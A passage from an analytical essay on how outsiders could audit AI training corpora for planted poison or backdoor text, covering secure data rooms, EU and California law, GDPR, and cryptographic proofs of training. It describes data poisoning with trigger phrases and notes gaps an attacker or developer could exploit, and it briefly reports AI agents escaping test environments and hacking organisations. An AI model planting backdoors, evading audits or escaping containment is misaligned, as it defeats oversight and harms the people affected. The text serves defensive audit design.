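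The rules on who may have access would also need to change. The Census Bureau accepts only researchers who have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to an American institution. A training corpus contains text from all over the world, so an audit team would need people who can read its languages.

### Months of waiting

The American system, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, operates mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve banks. The Census Bureau takes up to 12 weeks to review a proposal. The researcher then needs a background check, with fingerprints and an interview, which takes at least three to four months. New researchers must begin on site, without phones or internet access. They should allow six weeks for the Bureau to clear a result. These steps add up to seven or eight months, not counting the research itself, and a developer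 could release a model and replace it in that time.

The system is also small. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 317 applications that year through the portal for all 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Reviews took 53 days on average for data from one agency and 129 days for data from several. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew data, mostly for lack of staff. One, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, suspended access to all but six data sets and cancelled nearly all the projects using the rest. The Data Rescue Project's *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies* (2026) adds that six agencies have lost at least a third of their staff since January 2025.

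France's Secure Data Access Centre (CASD) runs a larger remote system, which puts a dedicated terminal in the researcher's office. CASD's *Activity Report 2024* (2025) lists 720 projects, 1,918 active users and 1,311 terminals, a fifth of them in other countries. New users must attend a session of about three hours, which CASD's *User Guide* (2025) says takes place monthly.

Neither system is expensive for an AI company. CASD's *Price List* gives a subsidised rate of €253 a month for one user and 20 approved outputs, plus €37 for the terminal. The US health statistics agency charges at least $3,000 per project and sometimes another $1,800 for vetting, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025), and the site may add its own fee. Delay would be a bigger problem for an audit than cost, but a standing group of reviewers, vetted before an audit begins, would avoid most of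 it.

### Checking what leaves the room

Researchers in a secure data room can see the records but cannot publish a result until someone has checked it. For tables, the main test is how many people each figure describes. Textbooks use a minimum of three, but most agencies prefer a higher number, such as 5, 10 or 20. Some agencies apply their limits rigidly, while others allow an exception if the researcher can show that the result is safe, important and out of the ordinary.

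Checking research outputs needs skilled staff, and the shortage of them limits how far secure data rooms can grow. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO, free software that does part of the checking. A researcher types "acro" before an ordinary command, and the software produces the table or model, tests it and marks it as a pass, a fail or a case for review. A person still makes the final decision. A pass means only that the result has met the minimum requirements, and the software does not yet check for differencing between tables.

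These methods do not work for quotations. Quoting a document is like publishing one person's whole questionnaire, which any minimum-count rule would forbid. The Census Bureau never releases information about particular individuals, and it may need to review even written descriptions of findings. A checker can count the people behind a figure, but has no comparable test for whether someone could recognise the author of a paragraph. Wen and Li's experiments suggest that a checker would often guess wrong, because AI models identified people from ordinary descriptions of their work.

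Checkers could treat each quotation as an exception and ask how many unrelated sources contain the passage, whether it describes a private person, and whether a summary would be enough. A trigger phrase found on 250 websites would pass easily, but a single suspicious conversation probably would not. The auditor might have to report only that "one conversation contains an instruction for the assistant to favour a company", and readers would have to trust that description. Similarly, the Census Bureau clears researchers' results faster if they release only the direction and statistical significance of an estimate.

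### Can the rules replace trust?

The best-known criticism of the Five Safes framework is that its five parts depend on each other. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, reject the idea that more safety in one part can make up for less in another. They compare the framework to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down the rest. For example, a dishonest user may describe the project falsely, and a remote desktop doesn't stop that user from copying the screen.

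A rough calculation supports them on the last point. A reviewer who photographs a new 500-word screen every five seconds would capture about 2.9 million words in an eight-hour day, or about 3,800 documents of 1,000 tokens each. That is more than the strict detector in the earlier example would flag in a corpus of 260 million documents. In an on-site room where phones are banned, a reviewer can take away little more than they can remember.

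Culnane and colleagues also point out that many breaches come from curiosity, such as looking up a neighbour or a partner, and that people are more tempted when they are unlikely to be caught. Reviewers should therefore be unable to search the corpus by name. Another criticism is that the framework does not require anyone to reassess the risk as new outside data appears, or to prefer strong technical protections such as differential privacy. Reassessment has become more pressing as identifying people from text has become cheaper.

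The main argument for managed access is its track record. DRAGoN reports no evidence that researchers have used confidential data maliciously, but substantial evidence that they break procedures, by accident or on purpose. Participants in its 2021 workshop thought punishments did little to change behaviour and preferred training that makes users feel responsible for the data.

This record is encouraging, but it may not apply to a training corpus. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed, because a photograph of a screen leaves no trace on the server. Social scientists also have little to gain from leaking a stranger's survey answers, whereas a rival company might pay for details of a developer's data. The record is therefore better evidence for admitting a few trained reviewers to a closely monitored room than for giving many people remote access.

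Bailie and Gong defend the framework differently, by interpreting it through contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. On this reading, an agency can use surveys and interviews to find out whether people would consider the whole arrangement appropriate, and does not have to combine the five answers into one measure of risk.

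This answer would not stop a reviewer from photographing the text, but it helps explain why parts of a corpus need different rules. Someone who posts on a public forum expects strangers to read the post, while someone who describes an illness to a chatbot usually does not. Bailie and Gong also note that agencies apply the Five Safes to themselves, so the framework does not examine the sender. That is a more serious weakness when the sender is a company that could be hiding its own misconduct.

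### When a company owns the data

Social Science One, which two American professors founded in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data, ran into delays and data errors. Facebook delayed the main release until February 2020 because of privacy concerns, and by then the project's funders had threatened to withdraw. The data described about 38 million web links that people had shared, with noise added for differential privacy. An Italian researcher later noticed that the figures did not match another Facebook report. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. Academics had been using the faulty data for a year and a half.

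An independent host can take over some control from the company. Meta contracted with one such host, CASD, in 2023 to give researchers secure access to Facebook data, and again in 2024 for up to seven projects using American Instagram data. A host can vet users, keep logs and check outputs, but it still depends on the company to send complete data.

Companies can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examined X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024 and found that all four restricted researchers while commercial partners kept extensive access. X ended its academic programme in 2023 and directed researchers to paid plans costing up to $5,000 a month. Burnat and Davidson blame institutions rather than technology and propose giving researchers more access as they earn more trust. They also consider compulsory company review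 before publication a breach of EU requirements. A developer that checked an audit's outputs could similarly block an embarrassing finding in the name of privacy.

Copyright lawsuits have led to rooms where outsiders can inspect the training data itself. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed to an inspection at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a confidentiality agreement, and leave their phones and computers outside. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

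In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the newspapers' lawyers and experts searched training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers could not use it to show where copied articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested.

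These inspections show that a developer can let an opponent examine its training data without publishing it. The lawyers knew which articles to search for, so their task was easier than that of an auditor looking for an unknown trigger. They could also complain to a judge. Auditors who can't would at least need an independent host to keep copies of their work.

### A graded audit

An audit could begin with results that expose nobody and give a few people more detail only when there is a reason. It might work like this:

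1. The developer runs an agreed detector on the whole corpus. The auditor receives only counts, broken down by source and stage of training.
2. If a count is higher than expected, approved reviewers see a short passage from each flagged document, with names masked.
3. A reviewer who finds a passage suspicious can open the full document and unmask a name, but must record the reason. A second reviewer then gives an independent opinion.
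4. If both think someone planted the text, the developer searches the whole corpus for any phrase that the suspicious documents share. An output checker approves what the auditor may publish.
5. If the evidence points to a crime, or the developer refuses to continue, the reviewers give a regulator the reference numbers of the documents. The regulator can then use its own legal powers to demand them.

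At about three minutes per document, two of the false-alarm rates from the earlier examples would give reviewers this much to read:

| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Reading load: corpus of 260 million documents | Corpus of 15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 260,000 documents, 13,000 hours | 15 million documents, 750,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 2,600 documents, 130 hours | 150,000 documents, 7,500 hours |

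With the stricter detector, one person could finish the smaller corpus in about a month, while the larger one would take ten people five or six months. Reading only a 50-token passage from each document would cut the 7,500 hours to 375 and expose much less personal information, but a short passage might not reveal a trigger that depends on a situation. In the earlier post-training example, reading all 100 or so false alarms in full would take only about five hours.

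Reviewers would also make mistakes. If the strict detector caught ten planted documents in the larger corpus, reviewers would see about 15,000 clean documents for each planted one, and their attention would wander. The audit team could mix in test documents it had written and measure how many the reviewers noticed. Decoys can also reveal misuse of data, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues recommend them. If each reviewer's test documents contained different invented personal details, a leaked copy could show who was responsible. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest alerts for unusual behaviour and limits on how much data a user can open, which would slow down anyone trying to photograph everything.

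### Who answers for a leak?

Researchers in the American data centres swear lifelong confidentiality. Anyone who breaks that oath faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. A developer acting alone can bind reviewers only by contract. The developer could sue a reviewer who leaked someone's medical history, but it could also threaten one who reported a backdoor, and the patient would have no say in either decision.

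Ideally, reviewers would answer to the independent host, which could suspend them and would keep the logs. A data protection authority could inspect those logs on behalf of people whose data is in the corpus. The contract should let reviewers report evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator without the developer's permission. The host could also publish how many documents reviewers had opened and how many names they had unmasked, so outsiders could judge whether the intrusion was proportionate.

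An insider who leaks text reveals the exact words, perhaps with the name attached. A statistical leak, such as one from differencing or a reconstruction attack, produces inferences that may be wrong, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Adding noise to the published counts doesn't protect against an insider, although logs and decoys may identify the culprit afterwards.

Published counts carry a small privacy risk for everyone in the corpus, whereas an insider can expose only the people in the documents that reviewers open. The host should therefore keep separate records of the privacy budget used for published results and of who has read which documents.

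## What can outsiders demand by law today?

As of December 2026, a secure data room for a training corpus would need the developer's agreement. The two main laws on training data, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require developers to publish a summary of the data, but neither gives private auditors a right to search the corpus. The European Commission can itself demand much more, and people who sue a developer can ask a court for access.

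### What EU law requires

The AI Act's main duties on training data are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Developers of general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, owe information to three audiences:

- The public gets a summary of the training content.
- Companies that build products on the model get the type and origin of the data and the methods of curating it, according to the European Commission's *Annex XII*.
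- The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, can request technical documentation, as can national authorities. Prighter's *Annex XI* shows that this includes the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and how it tried to detect unsuitable sources.

The developer has to describe how it detects unsuitable sources, which could include its defences against poisoning, but it does not have to show the data.

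The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets how much detail developers must publish about their training data. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three size brackets, and do not have to reveal the mix of sources. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an inadequate summary, but it will not check whether specific works are in the training data.

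The table shows what a reader of the summary would learn if someone had planted 250 documents in each kind of source.

| Where the planted documents are | What the developer must publish | What the reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Common Crawl | The name of any public collection that supplies more than 3% of the public text used | "Common Crawl" |
| Pages from the developer's own crawler | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | At most, the site's name in a long list |
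| A private supplier's collection | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Perhaps "example conversations" |
| Users' conversations | The products they came from | The name of a chatbot |
| Synthetic text | The models that generated it | The names of those models |

If a developer's own crawl covered 38.3 million domains, like the Common Crawl data set described earlier, the list would contain 3.8 million domains. For a comment planted on a newspaper's website, the list would show only the newspaper's domain. If the developer got the page from Common Crawl, that domain could be missing too, because the list covers only the developer's own crawling. The 250 documents, at 1,000 tokens each, would add 250,000 tokens to a corpus in the "more than 10 trillion" bracket.

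The domain list is more useful for detecting a slant. An auditor could compare it with a list of known propaganda sites and learn that one of them was a large source, but not how much text that site supplied or what the text contained.

### What the AI Office can demand for itself

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request a developer's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* or send independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm).

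The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the evaluators access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do, which could keep an auditor's search terms from the company.

The regulation does not mention training data, so it is unclear whether evaluators could demand the corpus. One argument for access is that some of the developer's employees can presumably open the corpus, and the list of possible types of access is not exhaustive. The argument against is that Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a corpus is not part of the finished model. The power to request additional information seems to be a stronger legal basis, provided the Office can link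 its request to a specific duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a suspected backdoor in such a model would be a plausible reason to demand the relevant documents. A general search for anything suspicious would be harder to justify.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing'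 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

None of the reported questions to the two companies were about training data. Stanciuc adds that legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. The same exemption might apply to a corpus until the developer releases a model trained on it.

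Outsiders can prompt an investigation but not direct it. An employee who knows about planted data can use the Office's whistleblower tool. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain about its training summary, among other things. If the Office finds a serious problem, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. But Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

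### California's summaries and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic text.

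The first summaries were vague, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed data sets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. An author could not tell from it whether a particular book was in the corpus. An auditor looking for planted text would learn even less from it than from the EU summary, which names some websites.

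xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, compelling it to speak and enforcing rules too vague to follow. It said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", in a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret.

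xAI has appealed, so the ruling is not final. Its argument is hard to reconcile with the summaries that other companies have published, because a competitor could learn very little from OpenAI's. The argument would be stronger against a law that required the exact data mix, but weaker against a confidential audit.

The EU already has rules for handling such secrets. When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the AI Act, the developer has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. The implementing regulation lets a few named outside lawyers and experts read the unredacted documents, if necessary on the Commission's premises. They cannot work for the accused company or pass on what they read. A similar arrangement could let auditors see commercially sensitive training data.

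### What the summaries leave out

Orr argues that even a more detailed list of contents would not make developers accountable. Outsiders would still not know how a crawler selects pages, why a developer chose one data set over another, or how the developer judged the data's suitability. Orr adds that documentation tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy account written afterwards, which hides the points where someone could have objected.

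This criticism applies most directly to value-shaping content. An auditor cannot tell from a list of sources whether a slant came from the web itself or from a filter that removed one side's pages. An auditor who knew how the filter worked could test it on examples from both sides. An account of the developer's practices would not reveal planted documents, but it could show an auditor where to look first, such as at conversations the developer accepted from a supplier without checking them.

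Developers have a reasonable security objection to publishing those practices, because attackers could use them to get past the filters. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the details from everyone, since developers can give them to an auditor in confidence.

### Auditors in the United States

US rules on independent auditors are still at an early stage. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to give evaluators access or to show anyone their training data.

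Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard existed for rigorously auditing the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators at Anthropic would have similar access to its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

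Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. He also argued that auditors need access to staff more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. His warning is fair for a corpus of billions of documents, but employees could easily be unaware of a planted text. The offer is also voluntary, and access comparable to a risk team's might not include the corpus, since such a team may work mainly with the finished model.

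### May an auditor read personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people in a corpus, but it also limits who can check the corpus on their behalf. Opening a document that names someone counts as processing personal data, which requires one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Asking everyone in the corpus for consent would be impossible. A regulator could rely on a public task that the law has given it. A private auditor would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which involves three tests:

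1. The auditor must have a lawful and genuine purpose, such as finding a backdoor.
2. The processing must be necessary for that purpose. An auditor who could have learned the same thing from a count would struggle to justify reading the documents.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the auditor's purpose.

A graded audit would help pass the second and third tests, because reviewers would open only documents that an earlier search had flagged as suspicious. A developer could avoid needing a separate legal ground by hiring the auditor as its "processor". But a processor must follow the developer's instructions, so the auditor would lose its independence.

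Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing information about health, political opinions, religion, sex life and several other subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban. Almost any large collection of chatbot conversations would contain at least one sensitive item.

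One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply to a politician's blog, but not to a patient's private conversation or to a forum post about a neighbour's illness. The exceptions for substantial public interest and scientific research are more promising, but both need a basis in EU or national law. Without such a law, a private audit of raw conversations would be legally risky.

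Developers face much the same difficulty when they train on the data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training a model in some cases. Its opinion did not cover sensitive data. A developer that considers it lawful to train on a conversation would find it awkward to argue that the GDPR forbids any check for poison. But it could reasonably argue that the check should run on its own computers and that outsiders should see only the results.

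### When is a result anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so an auditor can publish it freely. Information is anonymous if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The developer still needs a legal ground for searching the training data, because the search itself processes personal data.

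A count of 250 documents containing a trigger phrase would normally be anonymous under the regulation, but the two counts that together exposed Maria Lind in the earlier example would not. The regulation sets no minimum count or value of ε that makes a result anonymous. Auditors would need to justify their own limits and consider all their published results together.

Whether redacted text is anonymous can depend on who receives it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU banking agency had sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice held that such data can be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the writers, even though it remains personal data for the agency, which can match the codes to names.

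On that reasoning, redacted conversations could be anonymous for an auditor in a sealed room. But Li's cheap attack on Anthropic's interviews worked without a key, and as the cost of identification falls, more redacted text will count as personal data. An auditor would have to show that the room prevented such attacks, for example by having no internet connection and no AI model that could identify the writers.

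### Platform research as a legal model

The EU's Digital Services Act already makes some companies open confidential data to outsiders. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, explaining what data the project needs and how the researcher will protect it.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the outcome and needs the data to study systemic risks.
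3. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for access.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides.

The main advantage of legally required access over voluntary schemes such as Social Science One is that the company does not make the final decision. Privacy is not a separate ground for objecting, because the regulator addresses it when setting the conditions of access, which can include a secure data room.

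For Article 40 to work for training data, legislators would have to extend it to AI developers, add planted content to the permitted subjects of research, and let some auditors keep their search terms secret. It also excludes commercial auditors, and its duty to publish results could conflict with a confidential investigation.

Article 37 of the same Act may be a better model for regular checks. It requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to "all relevant data and premises". Its weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. A law on training data could combine the two, with a regulator choosing the auditors and developers covering the cost through a fee.

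Legal rights still need enforcement. The EU Digital Services Act's rules for access to non-public platform data did not take effect until October 2025, three years after the Act became law. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Is privacy a pretext?

Critics suspect that companies invoke privacy to avoid scrutiny. The platforms that Burnat and Davidson examined restricted researchers more than commercial partners, which is hard to explain by concern for users. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues more generally that the companies building AI systems should not decide what the public learns about them.

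Outside audits do carry a privacy risk, however. An academic's app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and that data then reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. People whose data is in a training corpus would have no more control over a careless auditor than those users had over the app. A company can also sincerely care about privacy and still find it a convenient reason to refuse an audit.

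In their copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* and other publishers asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over the conversations with identifying details removed, under a court order limiting who could see them. The limit on access matters more than the redaction, which offers weak protection on its own.

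Outsiders can test a developer's motives by offering it a less intrusive audit. Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw conversations, but a poor one for refusing to run an approved detector and return 20 rounded counts. The developer might object that counts for each source would reveal its data mix. It should then have to identify the secret, as the Californian judge expected of xAI, so that a regulator could decide whether broader categories would protect that secret.

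## How can an auditor know the data shown is the data used?

The methods described so far work only if the auditor searches the same corpus the developer trained on. A developer might gain a lot by swapping the corpus before an audit, as might an employee who planted something and can still edit the files, whereas a statistical agency gains nothing by swapping its census file before a researcher arrives. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an auditor whom everyone trusts cannot prevent this, because the parties can alter their data before they hand it over. OpenMined acknowledged that its trial with EleutherAI included no proof that the data was genuine.

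A dishonest developer could show the auditor a different corpus, or the real one with a few documents missing. Omission is much harder to notice, because removing 250 documents from a corpus of 260 million barely changes its statistics. Legal penalties for false disclosure deter developers only if someone can detect the deception.

### Fixing the contents with a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a data set's contents. The usual form for a large collection is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of individual documents in pairs. For a corpus of four documents, it works like this:

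1. Software hashes each document, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It joins *a* and *b* and hashes the result to get *ab*. It does the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*.
3. It joins *ab* and *cd* and hashes them to get a single value, the root.
4. The developer publishes the root or gives it to a regulator, with the date.

Suppose the auditor later asks for the third document. The developer supplies it along with the hashes *d* and *ab*. The auditor hashes the document to get *c*, combines that with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *cd* with *ab*. If the result matches the root, the document is the one the developer committed to, because changing even a comma would give a different root. The auditor can check this without seeing the other three documents. The check stays small as the corpus grows. For 15 billion documents, it needs 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

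Hashes can leak a little information, because anyone who guesses the exact text of a short document can hash the guess and check for a match. Adding a secret random number to each document before hashing prevents this.

Once the root is public, the auditor can demand documents at random positions, and the developer cannot replace them. A program that reads the whole corpus can also recompute the root, which would expose even a single missing document. An employee who planted text before the hashing could therefore not delete it later without being noticed.

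But the root cannot prove that nothing was left out. If the developer trained on five documents but built the tree from four, every check would still succeed. Hashing each batch of text as the software feeds it to the model makes such an omission harder, provided the developer cannot bypass the hashing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that tie a data set's fingerprint to the finished model's. These records make later tampering detectable, but a developer that signs its own records can still sign a false one.

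### Replaying parts of the training run

To link the corpus to the model, someone has to check the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a check a proof of training data. Developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. Under this scheme, the developer gives a verifier the checkpoints, the code and the data in the order the model read it. The verifier then makes three checks:

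1. The developer must have derived the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one character would produce a completely different order, so it is hard to invent a second data set that fits the same checkpoints.
2. A model briefly predicts text it has just read better than other text. For a sample of documents, the verifier calculates the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the document, where loss measures how badly the model predicts. This difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model read the document.
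3. The verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next on the claimed data and compares the weights. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

With a 1 per cent sample of the data, the first two checks take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. Retraining takes additional computing, so the verifier can do it for only a few segments.

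The team tested this method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The method could detect invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, and data that the developer falsely claimed to have used. Hidden additions are harder to detect because a verifier cannot test the model on text it has never been shown. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one of the 18 segments, the memory check did not detect it. But the weights had changed unusually much in that segment, and retraining confirmed the addition.

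That addition came to about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues planted in their largest corpus. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and cannot yet find inserted backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because the data does not exist until the model generates it.

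Attackers have beaten related schemes. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that they can forge the logs used in proof of learning, an earlier method based on replaying checkpoints, with less computation than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues designed their checks to stop the published attacks, but do not claim the checks will stop new ones.

Liu and Sharma's software, described in *Training Witnesses* (2026), comes closer to what an auditor needs. It records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every update, and replays a random 1 per cent of updates to check them. It detected added, omitted and substituted text. It added at most 19 per cent to training time in tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

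If an auditor has a 1 per cent chance of replaying each update, a developer who secretly alters *k* updates escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵏ. A developer who plants 250 documents, one per update, has an 8 per cent chance of escaping. Putting them all in a single large update raises that chance to 99 per cent, although a backdoor planted in one burst might fade during the rest of training.

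The scheme also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult. That may be enough for academic competitions, their first intended use, but a large company would have far more time and skill to defeat it.

### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a developer trained a model correctly on a committed data set, while hiding both the model and the data. Checking such a proof takes seconds or less. Producing it takes much more computation, because the developer has to express every multiplication as an equation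 and prove that all the equations hold.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this to audits. The developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the hidden data, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. Checking 1,020 flower photographs for copies of a copyrighted image cost $108, or about 10 cents per picture. At that price, checking 260 million documents would cost $26 million and checking 15 billion would cost $1.5 billion, though checking text or using newer methods may cost less.

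Proving the training takes much longer. The table gives some published times from *zkDL* (2023), *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | One training update on 64 examples | Under 1 second | *zkDL* |
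| VGG-11, an image classifier | One training update | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning update to a small add-on | About 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | The model's score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. A million such proofs, run one after another, would take nearly eight years, and pretraining changes all the weights rather than a small add-on. The last proof in the table is more practical because it skips the training, but it shows only how well a committed model predicts text the auditor chooses, not what data the model was trained on.

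*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimated that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026). At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

One proposal is for the developer to prove only randomly chosen parts of the training run. The developer would publish a Merkle root of the data set before training and hash intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between machines, so that the developer could not fabricate a run. The developer could also prove that an agreed classifier flags less than a certain share of the corpus, without showing any documents.

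Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to training costs and that a working prototype would take about three years to build. Nobody has built it yet, and the design does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token. Because it relies on samples, it could also miss the few updates that used planted text.

Another way to hide data is multi-party computation, in which the owner splits each number into random-looking shares, for example 7 into 52 and −45, and gives each share to a different computer. Together the computers can calculate a result from numbers that none of them can read. The data stays private only if the computers don't pool their shares, so different organisations should run them.

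Lycklama and colleagues use this method to train and audit models, and their system issues a receipt that ties the model to its data. To check the data against the receipt later, the system treats the numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on as the coefficients of a polynomial:

*g*(*B*) = *x*₁*B* + *x*₂*B*² + *x*₃*B*³ + …

The method evaluates the polynomial at a random point and checks the value against the commitment. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so altered data would almost certainly give a different value. The receipt is a few hundred bytes long, however large the data set is.

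Training takes far longer than checking the receipt. One pass through the data took 119 seconds for a model with 3,000 parameters. For a language model with 85 million parameters and 2,500 short examples, Lycklama and colleagues extrapolate 5.4 days, including about 11 minutes for the receipt. Those examples contain at most 320,000 tokens, and at the same rate, training on Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would take about 12,000 years.

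If the auditor may see the data, ordinary retraining is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compares the two on a simple statistical model with 262,144 records. Training and auditing by retraining took 7 seconds, while training with a zero-knowledge proof took 72 seconds.

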